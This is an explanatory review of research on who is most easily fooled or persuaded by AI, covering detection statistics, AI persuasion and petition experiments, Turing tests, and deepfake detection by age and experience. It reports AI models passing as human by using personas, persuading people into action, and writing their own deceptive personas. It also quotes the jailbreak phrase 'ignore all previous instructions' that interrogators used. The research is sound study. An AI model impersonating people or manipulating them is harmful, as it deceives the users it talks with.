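# Who is most easily fooled or persuaded by AI systems

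## What being fooled and being persuaded mean, and how they are measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write messages that readers mistake for their bank's and hold conversations that change people's political opinions. Other AI systems produce deepfakes, which are images, voice recordings or videos made or altered to look or sound real. People respond very differently to such content, and researchers have run many experiments to find out whether age, education, trust or experience with AI explains the differences, partly to help identify whom to protect. That requires knowing whether the differences between groups are large, and whether a trait that protects someone in one task also protects them in another. The answers depend heavily on what a study counts as being fooled or persuaded.

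### Three outcomes

Being fooled means holding a false belief about what something is, such as taking a bot for a person or a scam for a real message. Being persuaded means changing an opinion, belief or choice in the direction an AI argued for, whether or not that direction is right. Someone who changes their mind because a chatbot gave them accurate facts about a vaccine has been persuaded without being fooled, and people can be persuaded by a chatbot they know is a machine. The third outcome is action, such as clicking a link, paying or following advice. Action doesn't always match the other two outcomes, because people click on things they half suspect and are sometimes too busy to answer scams they believe.

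Who is most easily persuaded can depend on whether a study measures opinion or action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to talk UK adults into signing real petitions. In the second, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. But across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first, the ones that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05, though 15 points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation). In an exploratory analysis, opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who did.

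Susceptibility is how likely a person is to be fooled or persuaded once a deception or argument reaches them. Exposure is how often that happens, and both are separate from the size of the harm. Suppose a man receives two scam messages a year, falls for 10% of them and loses £20,000 each time, while his daughter receives fifty, falls for 2% and loses £100 each time. He is five times as susceptible as she is, but she falls for scams five times as often, and his expected yearly loss is forty times hers. Exposure can differ widely in practice. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) reported that 49% of US adults ever use chatbots and that most people over 50 do not.

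### Sensitivity and response bias

Researchers usually test how easily people are fooled by showing them a mix of real and fake items and asking them to judge each one. The percentage correct is a poor summary, because someone who tends to answer "fake" can get the same score as someone who tends to answer "real". Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates a person's ability to distinguish real items from fakes and their tendency to favor one answer. It assumes that each item gives the person some impression of "fakeness", and that they answer "fake" whenever this impression passes a cutoff. It also assumes that the impressions for real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for fakes.

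Let H be the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and F the share of real items that the person calls fake. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard methods of calculation. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, and a d′ of zero means guessing. Response bias, c, locates the cutoff. At zero it lies midway between the averages. A negative c is a leaning towards "fake" and a positive c a leaning towards "real". (Studies that treat true items as the thing to detect have the signs the other way round.)

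Take two invented people, Anna and Ben, who each judge equal numbers of real and fake items.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake (H) | 80% | 40% |
| Real items called fake (F) | 60% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Response bias, c | −0.55 | +0.55 |
| Fakes taken for real | 20% | 60% |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling fakes from real items, but Ben accepts three times as many fakes as Anna does, and she mistrusts three times as many real items as he does. If neither had leaned toward answering "real" or "fake", each would have scored about 62%, so their leanings barely reduce their accuracy but greatly affect how often they are fooled. A study that counts only the fakes people catch would rank Anna far above Ben.

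Which of them is better off depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In an inbox where one message in a hundred is fake, Anna would discard about 59 genuine messages for every hundred messages she received, and Ben about 20. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best cutoff, based on the odds that an item is genuine and the relative harm of the two errors. At this rate of fakes, Ben's habit is right if missing a fake does about 70 times as much harm as rejecting something genuine, and Anna's is right if it does about 140 times as much. Anna's suspicion might suit a message that could empty a pension account, but it would be a nuisance for nearly everything else.

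The same two measures apply to other tasks. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), H is the share of AI chat partners that people identified as AI, and F is the share of human partners they mistook for AI. The calculation leaves out "not sure" answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity is then the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and the leaning is a general readiness to accept the AI's advice.

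### Age, education and thinking style in judging headlines

Research on human-written news best illustrates why the separation matters. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data of 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people judged headlines true or false, 256,337 times in total. People were right 68% of the time, with an average d′ of 1.19 and no overall leaning towards either "true" or "false".

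Older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Those two standard deviations older, or about 31 years, had a d′ 0.38 higher (95% interval 0.29 to 0.47) and were more inclined to answer "false". Of the three traits, analytical thinking was most strongly associated with d′. Participants who scored two standard deviations higher on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, had a d′ 0.66 higher and were also more inclined to answer "false". Formal education made almost no difference to sensitivity (0.07, interval 0.00 to 0.13), but more educated participants were slightly more inclined to call headlines true, whether or not they were.

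The result for age seems to conflict with earlier findings, which Sultan and colleagues review, that older adults visit more low-quality news sites and share more false stories. Both can be true if judgement, exposure and action are measured separately. Someone can be good at telling true from false when a researcher asks, and still see more false stories and share them without considering whether they are true.

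None of these studies tested AI content. The search for studies ended in November 2022, and participants judged whether a claim was true, not whether a person or a machine had made it. Knowledge of the world helps with headlines, which may be why age helped, but it is less obviously useful for judging a synthetic face. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse pattern for AI-made portraits, with human sensitivity falling from the twenties to the sixties and response bias near zero at all ages.

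*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested 274 Americans on 80 political headlines. Sensitivity (how well people told true headlines from false ones) and cutoff (how convincing a headline had to seem before they accepted it) each independently predicted who believed the false ones. The cutoff was much the stronger predictor. For headlines that suited the participant's own politics, its standardised coefficients were −0.67 and −0.49 in two halves of the data, against −0.27 and −0.14 for sensitivity. Some of that gap may come from measurement, since the sensitivity scores were a good deal less reliable than the cutoff scores. Cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking went with higher sensitivity both here and in a second study on COVID-19 vaccines, but none of the 15 traits measured was robustly related to the cutoff, which makes gullible people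 harder to identify by questionnaire. The distinction also matters for remedies, because practice at spotting errors offers little to a person who accepts nearly everything, and a warning that only makes people more suspicious would lead them to reject true claims as well.

### Persuasion effects and differences between groups

In a detection task, researchers can score each participant because everyone judges many items with known answers. They cannot measure how much a chatbot persuaded any one person, because someone who moves ten points towards a policy after a conversation might have moved some of the way without it. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or to none. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' averages.

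In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Elite debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

A trait is a moderator if the size of such an effect varies with it. The same researchers tested 14 possible moderators of AI's lead over human persuaders. Without a correction for the number of tests, 14 independent tests of traits that make no difference would produce at least one "significant" result about half the time. Two moderators, prior knowledge of the issue and prior opinion, remained significant after the researchers made this correction. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed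 (the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable (the 75th), perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move.

Missing a real moderator is just as easy. Andrew Gelman (2023) shows why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. If half of N people get the persuasive conversation, and their opinions have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average effect, meaning its typical error from chance, is 2σ/√N. If the sample is then split equally into old and young, each half gives an estimate based on half as many people, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. The difference therefore has a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice as large. If the true difference is also half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard error shrinks with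 the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

Suppose the average effect is 10 points, made up of 12.5 among the old and 7.5 among the young, and σ is 25. A study needs about 196 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but about 3,136, or 16 times as many, to have the same chance of detecting the five-point difference between old and young. With only 196 people, the chance of detecting that difference is around 10%, and Gelman shows that the studies that do reach significance overstate it more than threefold on average. The multiple of 16 assumes that the difference is half the average effect. If the conversation moved one group by 15 points and the other by 5, four times the sample would be enough, and if it moved only one group, the original 196 people would be enough. Groups of unequal size require a larger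 sample. If the group of interest makes up a tenth of the sample, as people over 75 might, detecting the five-point difference takes roughly 8,700 participants.

So "no significant difference between old and young" is often weak evidence that the two groups are alike. In the study of 196 people, even an estimated difference of exactly zero would come with a 95% interval of about 14 points either way, which is wider than the whole average effect. By contrast, Sultan and colleagues report no credible effect of gender on sensitivity, and their interval of −0.05 to 0.07, against an average d′ of 1.19, is evidence that any difference is small. Comparing two groups' scores on a detection task is also less demanding than comparing persuasion effects, since it involves one subtraction instead of two. But the factor of 16 applies again to claims that a warning or a training course helps one group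 more than another.

### People whom online studies miss

Recruiting more participants does not help if they don't represent the population being studied. Much of the evidence on AI and susceptibility comes from online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for pay. Legleye, Chauvet and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who are the online panelists* that such panels cannot represent the general population. Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025) point out in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* that web surveys miss people who have no internet access or lack the skills to take part. *Are we stepping into the future?* reports that web respondents in the United Kingdom have come to resemble the population more closely over the past decade. However, they still resemble it less than internet users as a whole do, and internet users still under-represent older and less educated people.

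The older people who do take part are unusual for their age. *Recruiting older adult participants through crowdsourcing platforms* (2022) found that those on two popular research platforms, Mechanical Turk and Prolific, were generally healthy, well educated and active users of technology. Finding such a site, registering and learning to complete tasks on it takes digital skill that many 80-year-olds lack. Samples like these will tend to make old age look safer than it is wherever digital skill protects people, and Sultan and colleagues give this warning about their own result. Their data also show how much recruitment can matter. Participants from Mechanical Turk had a d′ 0.60 higher than those from Lucid, another online panel, a bigger gap than the one between people 31 years apart in age. Sultan and colleagues also included only healthy adults, so their results do not cover people with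 dementia. Weighting the answers by age cannot fix these problems, because it only gives more weight to the older people who are already online.

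## Telling a chatbot from a person

Mistaking a chatbot for a person is the most basic way of being fooled by an AI, and researchers study it with a method older than chatbots. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, each presenting itself as human. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes what people now call the Turing test. Many researchers use an easier two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and then answers "human" or "AI".

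The two-party and three-party tests measure slightly different things. In a two-party test, interrogators who tend to give strangers the benefit of the doubt will call many machines human, so a machine's score means little without real people's score in the same test. In a three-party test, the interrogator has to choose which of two witnesses is the person, so this tendency cancels out and guessing produces a score of 50%. Interrogators can also compare the machine with an actual person instead of with their idea of one.

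### Tests with one partner at a time

The largest of these tests was "Human or Not?", an online game that the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched in 2023. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. The paper *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 1.5 million people played in the first month and guessed right in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time with human partners and 60% of the time with bots. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.87 and a slight bias towards guessing "human".

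Some apparent differences in skill between players came from how readily they guessed "human". Very polite players recognised only 52.2% of bots but 80.9% of humans. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart whichever answer they favoured, was 0.93, no worse than everyone else's. Rude players recognised 63.6% of bots and 76.2% of humans, for a d′ of 1.06. Rudeness may have provoked more revealing replies, or rude players may have had more practice.

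On age, AI21 Labs reported only that younger groups guessed right slightly more often than older ones. Success also varied somewhat by country. With millions of games, even a difference too small to matter would be statistically significant. The game also required no registration, which limited what the company could learn about its players.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public game with conversations of up to five minutes. They recruited 1,979 players through social media and tested many versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, each with different instructions. Interrogators judged the best version to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Players who said they knew more about LLMs were more accurate (p = 0.012), but age, gender, education and frequency of chatbot use made no significant difference. Accuracy also rose with the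 number of games played. One middling version of GPT-4 convinced 43% of interrogators that it was human in their first games and, based on the published counts, about 28% in later ones.

Practice is a plausible reason for that improvement, but nearly half the players left after one game, and those who stayed were probably keener to begin with. Most of the bots were also fairly easy to catch, so a knowledgeable player had plenty to notice. The worst version of GPT-4 convinced only 6% of interrogators.

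A more controlled test did not replicate the finding about knowledge. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) tested 500 paid online participants, who played one round each. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people who knew more about LLMs would do better, but those people did no better (p = 0.87). Frequent chatbot users had no advantage either. Older people were less accurate this time (p = 0.025), but the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis of several traits, where one result this strong would not be surprising by chance.

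The title of that paper also slightly overstates the result. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, close to chance, but they judged real people human 67% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant. Together, the two rates give a d′ of about 0.34, which means interrogators told the two apart poorly but better than chance.

### A person and a machine side by side

The most thorough text study is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025. Its participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers from Prolific. Each played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and received no feedback along the way. Some of the AI models got only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they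 were human. Others also got instructions to adopt a "persona", that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of games when it was given a persona, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without the persona, the rates were 36% and 38%. The rate for ELIZA was 23%. These figures are averages across two groups of participants, whose results differed.

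| Share of games in which interrogators chose the AI as the human | Online workers | Undergraduates | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 6 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 19 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 9 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 9 |

Jones and Bergen tested whether traits such as age, knowledge of LLMs and frequency of chatbot use predicted accuracy, and none did in both groups. They conclude that the ability to spot an AI is fairly evenly spread through the population. But the undergraduates did better than the online workers against every system in the table. Across all games, the undergraduates picked the right witness 61% of the time and the online workers 47%, a gap of 14 points (95% interval roughly 8 to 20, treating games as independent).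 Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, the gap was only 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

Shared knowledge may be one reason the undergraduates were more accurate. Students could ask each other about campus lunch spots or the latest slang, although the researchers had given the models the current psychology course offerings. Recognising the fellow student is enough to win, so shared knowledge would help against any machine, including ELIZA. But the undergraduates were more accurate with all but one type of question, so knowing the campus is unlikely to be the only reason. They may also have tried harder.

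Age may also matter, and the study is worse at ruling it out than it first appears. Almost all the undergraduates were within a few years of the same age, so their half of the study could hardly have detected an effect of age even if there was one. The undergraduates, who were 21 on average, did better than the online workers, who were 39 on average, but the groups differed in too many other ways to attribute this to age.

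Interrogators who said something bizarre, such as typing nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override a model's instructions, were the most successful, but few people tried either. Small talk was the most common approach, used in 61% of games, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Interrogators who judged correctly often cited how a witness handled questions, or a lack of knowledge that suggested a person. These results don't prove that the questions themselves work, because skilled interrogators may be more likely to think of them.

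A third experiment gave 205 online workers fifteen minutes per game. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Again, no trait predicted accuracy, including age, education, knowledge of LLMs and chatbot use. The workers' ages varied widely, so this result on age is more informative than the one from the undergraduates.

The null results from the text studies are decent evidence against a large advantage for people who know AI well, at least when a model has good instructions, but weak evidence against a small one. The fifteen-minute experiment had 396 games. If its participants had divided evenly into people more and less familiar with AI, a gap of about 14 percentage points in accuracy would have had an 80% chance of reaching significance, while a gap of 5 points would usually have been missed.

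### Objections to the tests

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticize the design of such experiments. They object that participants in the three-party study switched between interrogator and witness, took no quiz to check that they understood the task, and earned nothing for being right. They also argue that no machine should be picked as the human more than 50% of the time, so a result like 73% is a sign that something went wrong.

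The complaint about incentives matters for comparisons between people because, if participants barely try, those who could have spotted the machine will score like those who couldn't. Interrogators took ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, for a person in almost a quarter of games, which gives the complaint some force. But some interrogators gave reasons for that verdict, writing that ELIZA was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

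The argument about 50% is weaker. A person who can't tell two witnesses apart will be right half the time, but one who notices a difference and misreads it will do worse. Jones and Bergen similarly argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

In their own three-party test, Rahimov and colleagues paid both the interrogator and the human witness a bonus for correct answers. Interrogators identified the AI in 93% of games when it had no persona and 71% when it had one. These results are less impressive given that the model, Llama 3.2 1B, is about one four-hundredth the size of the LLaMa model in the San Diego study. In a simpler two-minute test with one partner, the rates were 68% and 44%, but the partner was always a bot. Always answering "AI" would have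 scored 100%, so comparing the two tests can't show how much the three-party design improved people's ability to identify the AI.

The paper found no effect of age or gender in any condition, but each condition had only 29 to 41 participants. Splitting 41 people into an older and a younger half gives a reasonable chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 44 points, so these results provide almost no evidence about age. In one condition, people who rated their experience with AI as advanced did worse than intermediates, but those groups were also very small. The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists age and prior experience with AI among the things that influence accuracy, which its tests don't support.

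All of these experiments probably overstate how well people detect chatbots, because participants know that a machine may be writing to them and their only task is to spot it. Someone answering a message on a dating site is thinking about other things. Outside the laboratory, who gets fooled may depend largely on who suspects a machine in the first place, and these experiments can't measure that because they alert every participant to the possibility.

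### Speech, where experience seems to help

The results for speech look different. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and answer aloud, including voice versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Volunteers in a studio recorded conversations with the systems in English or Chinese, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. Then, in an online game, 397 people heard recordings and decided whether the second speaker was human or a machine, making 2,968 judgements in all.

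No system passed, as listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time but recognised real people in 87% of English recordings and 70% of Chinese ones. The systems' words were mostly fine, and the systems kept track of the conversation about as well as people did. But their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or breathed audibly.

In this study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger listeners also did better than older ones, while gender and education made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than demographics.

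A gap of nearly 15 points is unlikely to be a fluke unless one of the two groups was very small, but what it means is less certain. Participants rated their own familiarity before playing, and people who call themselves familiar with AI are likely to be younger on average, so the two findings may partly overlap. Hearing may also play a part, since these cues are in the sound and hearing declines with age. Machines took part in about 55% of the recordings collected, so people who were quicker to answer "machine" may have scored slightly higher without hearing anything that others missed. The listeners also only overheard conversations and could not ask questions of their own.

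### Do the differences vanish when the machines get good?

One explanation for this mixed record is that experience helps only when there are cues to detect. If a machine's messages were statistically identical to a person's, d′ would be zero for experts and novices alike. On this account, experience helped with speech because voice systems still sounded detectably different from people, and it helped in the Jones and Bergen website game because most of the bots were poor. It stops helping once a model with a good persona removes the cues, because everyone is then guessing.

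The San Diego table gives this some support. The gap between undergraduates and online workers is widest for the middling systems and narrow for the best and worst, as one would expect if nearly everyone spots the worst systems and almost no one spots the best. But each gap is uncertain by 11 to 17 points either way, so the pattern could be due to chance.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They could evidently perceive some difference between the two witnesses, but they mistook the model's cues for signs of a person.

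*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities. The researchers showed 3,824 online participants a short story and two written answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. All the answers were correct, so mistakes about the story couldn't reveal the author. Each participant chose once, some picking the AI's answer and others the human's. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to choose between the answers using 12 measurable features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation.

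The statistical model identified the source 98% of the time with GPT-4 and 93% with GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers still contained nearly all the information needed to tell them from a person's. But people's d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to pick the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick the human's. A judge with no bias toward either answer would be correct about 65% of the time at a d′ of 0.77 and about 55% at 0.27. When GPT-5 was the judge, it reached a d′ of about 2 on both tasks.

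Judges did worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4 partly because many still treated length as a sign of AI. This had been a valid clue with GPT-4, which wrote longer answers than people did. GPT-5's answers were no longer than a person's, but could be identified by their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors.

Experience with AI helped in only one of four comparisons. With GPT-4, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week did no better than others. With GPT-5, they did better at picking the AI's answer, and they relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length, but they did no better at picking the human's answer. That is odd, because the two tasks are logically the same choice. The one positive result may be a fluke and needs repeating. If it is real, it suggests a more complicated rule than the explanation above. Experience would add nothing when a cue is obvious, because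 everyone uses it, but frequent users would be the first to find a new cue when the old one stops working.

A Finnish experiment shows that an out-of-date cue can mislead people. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 judges question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, the newest model in any of these tests. The researchers expected the model to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

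The judges gave a reason for each provisional verdict. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), verdicts based on language scored −0.35. The most common error was to treat colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author, when the model could write it too. Verdicts based on personal memories and feelings scored 0.14, and those based on what judges knew about how LLMs work scored 0.29, though the last figure comes from only 24 verdicts and could be chance. The judges' assumptions about what machines can't do were a few years out of date. Thirty-six games are too few to show whether any type of person did better.

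Segersven and Henttonen also had the model write its own instructions from a description of the experiment. In the San Diego study, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did much worse without a persona supplied by the researchers. If newer models can produce a convincing human persona without that help, someone who wants to deceive people needs less skill.

Advice on what to ask a suspected bot goes out of date. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party test, asking about human experiences was one of the better approaches, and interrogators who did so were right 75% of the time, but it was one of the worst approaches in their later three-party study. The opponents and the format had both changed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a person who learned this approach from the 2024 test would have gained little from it in the later study. Self-rated knowledge of AI may also be out of date, since it could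 reflect facts about models that no longer exist.

### Longer texts

Most of this evidence comes from brief exchanges, and an advantage too small to notice in a chat could be substantial in an article. If each paragraph of a text gives a reader a little independent evidence about its author, d′ grows with the square root of the number of paragraphs. On a single paragraph, a reader with a d′ of 0.2 would be right about 54% of the time and a more experienced reader with a d′ of 0.4 about 58%, a difference that most of the studies above would miss. Over sixteen paragraphs, their d′ would rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and they would be right about 66% and 79% of the time.

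Writing style also matters. The chatbots that did best in these tests had instructions to sound like a particular kind of person, often with slang and spelling mistakes. A model writing a report or news article usually has no such instructions, and GPT-5 had none in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the only one in which frequent chatbot users had an advantage. Readers can also go back over an article, unlike players in a timed test.

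But more text helps only people who read the cues correctly. Someone who takes slang as proof that the writer is human will grow more certain of the wrong answer as they read more. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games come closest to testing this. Witnesses and interrogators exchanged almost three times as many messages as in the five-minute games, but the online workers still did no better than chance against LLaMa with its persona. They chose it over the person in 56% of the long games, compared with 65% of the short ones, but that improvement could be due to chance.

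## Telling synthetic faces, voices and videos from real ones

Viewers usually have to judge a photograph of a stranger by the image alone, because they can't question it and it rarely contains a statement to check. The best-known signs of a synthetic face are rendering errors, or artefacts, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, a hairline that meets the forehead oddly or glasses that merge into the skin. Synthetic videos can also have flickering faces, discoloured patches of skin and lips that don't match the words. With voices, listeners have to rely mostly on melody and rhythm, which were also the weak point of the voice systems in the speech experiment described earlier.

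Artefacts disappear partly because of how generators learn. Many of the faces in these experiments come from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces faces, a second classifies images as generated or photographed, and training adjusts the first until the second can no longer tell the difference. This tends to remove any flaw the second network can detect. People remove many of the remaining flaws by choosing which images to use. For *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) hand-picked their synthetic faces from a much larger pool and left out those with obvious flaws, and a fraudster can do the same.

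Synthetic faces can still differ from real ones in less visible ways. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller et al., 2023) proposed that generators tend to reproduce the most common features of their training photographs, so their faces are more average than real ones. Average faces tend to feel familiar, and people take that familiarity as a sign that a face is real. They may therefore judge synthetic faces to be real more often than they judge photographs to be real, an effect called hyperrealism. Viewers who do this score below 50%, like the interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human.

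### Average accuracy

Diel and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

They conclude that people perform at chance in every medium because every interval includes 50%, but the intervals also include much better performance. The audio interval includes both accuracy below 50% and accuracy of about 83%.

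Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, or about six more correct answers per hundred faces than guessing would give. That is almost the same as the average for all media in the table, but this time the estimate was precise enough to rule out 50%, and they conclude that people do better than chance.

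Neither average describes a fixed human ability. Stockner and colleagues found that results varied with publication year, study quality, deepfake type and how participants gave their answers. These are features of the studies, so they don't show which people are easier to fool. Both analyses also pool tests of older generators. Diel and colleagues finished their search in October 2024, and accuracy against current systems may well be lower.

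Diel and colleagues also estimate that people recognise a fake as fake only about 39% of the time. Overall accuracy can still be above 50% if people call most things real, including fakes. In most of these tests, researchers tell participants to look for fakes. When researchers instead showed people deepfakes without warning and asked what they had noticed, detection ranged from 0% to 83.5%, according to *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025). People noticed crude face swaps far more often than good ones.

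### A test made to resemble a news feed

*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested the same people on several media. The study recruited 1,276 fluent English speakers in North America through Prolific, about a fifth of them aged 65 or older. Participants scrolled at their normal browsing speed through a page that resembled a social media feed and judged whether each item was authentic or synthetic. The two surveys contained 194 items in total: 96 images, 30 voice recordings, 30 silent videos and 38 videos with sound. The clips lasted five or six seconds, and all the fakes came from tools available to the public before 2024. Participants did not learn how many items were fake or whether their answers were right.

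Participants were right 51.2% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for videos with sound, and human faces (46.6%) were harder to judge than animals (51.7%) or landscapes (54.7%). Participants correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of the items with synthetic content. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.09, meaning participants had almost no ability to tell the two apart, and show a clear bias towards answering "real" (c of about 0.33).

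Knowing about deepfakes made no detectable difference. People who said they had a comprehensive understanding of them were right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those who knew little or nothing. With about 124,000 judgements in total, the study would probably have detected a gap of two or three points. Group differences shrink when everyone is close to guessing, but that can't fully explain this result, because age made a difference with the same items.

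Older participants did worse in every medium, especially those with sound. But age accounted for only 4% of the variation in scores. The younger of two randomly chosen participants would have the better score about 56% of the time. The link between age and true ability is probably somewhat stronger, since luck also affects each person's score.

Accuracy was also lower for clips in languages that the participant didn't speak (51.3%, against 54.5% for languages they did). Cooke and colleagues infer that people who speak only one language may be easier to fool, but their evidence is weak. Only 75 participants were fluent in a second language, so the comparison is mostly between clips in English and clips in other languages, which may have been harder for other reasons. Even for silent videos, where knowing the language could help only with lip-reading, accuracy was 2.5 points lower when the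 language was unfamiliar. An earlier study by Müller and colleagues, which Cooke and colleagues cite, is better evidence because it compared groups of people. It found that native English speakers were better than non-native speakers at detecting synthetic English speech.

### Why older people do worse

Older people might be less able to tell fakes from real items, or they might just be readier to answer "real". For the images, voice recordings and silent videos in the Cooke study, the second explanation can't account for much of the gap. Half of those items were fake, and with equal numbers of each kind,

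accuracy = ½ + ½(H − F)

where H and F are again the shares of fakes and of real items that a person calls fake. For someone who can't tell the difference, H equals F, so they score 50% however strongly they lean towards one answer.

For videos with sound, participants had to say whether the sound, the picture, both or neither was fake, so guessing among the four answers wouldn't produce a score of 50%. Of the 38 videos, 23 had synthetic content, and someone who called them all authentic would have scored only 39%. The steep decline with age may therefore be partly due to older participants being more inclined to trust the videos.

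Studies of still faces also suggest that sensitivity falls with age. Kim and colleagues' test of AI-made portraits, described earlier, found this decline, with response bias near zero at all ages. Washburn and colleagues had 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 rate faces from certainly fake to certainly real in a brain scanner. Both groups rated the synthetic faces as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in the older group. Older people seem to judge the faces differently, since a general readiness to trust pictures would have raised their ratings of the photographs as well.

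Cooke and colleagues speculate that declining eyesight and hearing explain the age difference. Washburn and colleagues excluded people with uncorrected sight problems, so poor vision is unlikely to explain their result. Poor vision should also have brought older participants' ratings of real and synthetic faces closer together, but they were further apart. Subtler losses of vision could still matter if they hide small artefacts but not the misleading averageness of synthetic faces.

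Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function...*, tested more directly whether hearing loss explains why older listeners are worse at telling synthetic speech from real speech. People usually lose high frequencies first as they age, and synthetic speech appears to have less detail at those frequencies. They therefore removed everything above 4 kHz from sentences spoken by people and by Google's WaveNet voices, an older system. If hearing loss were the reason, this should have brought younger listeners down to the same level as older ones. But adults aged 54 to 79 did worse than those aged 22 to 38 both with and without the high frequencies.

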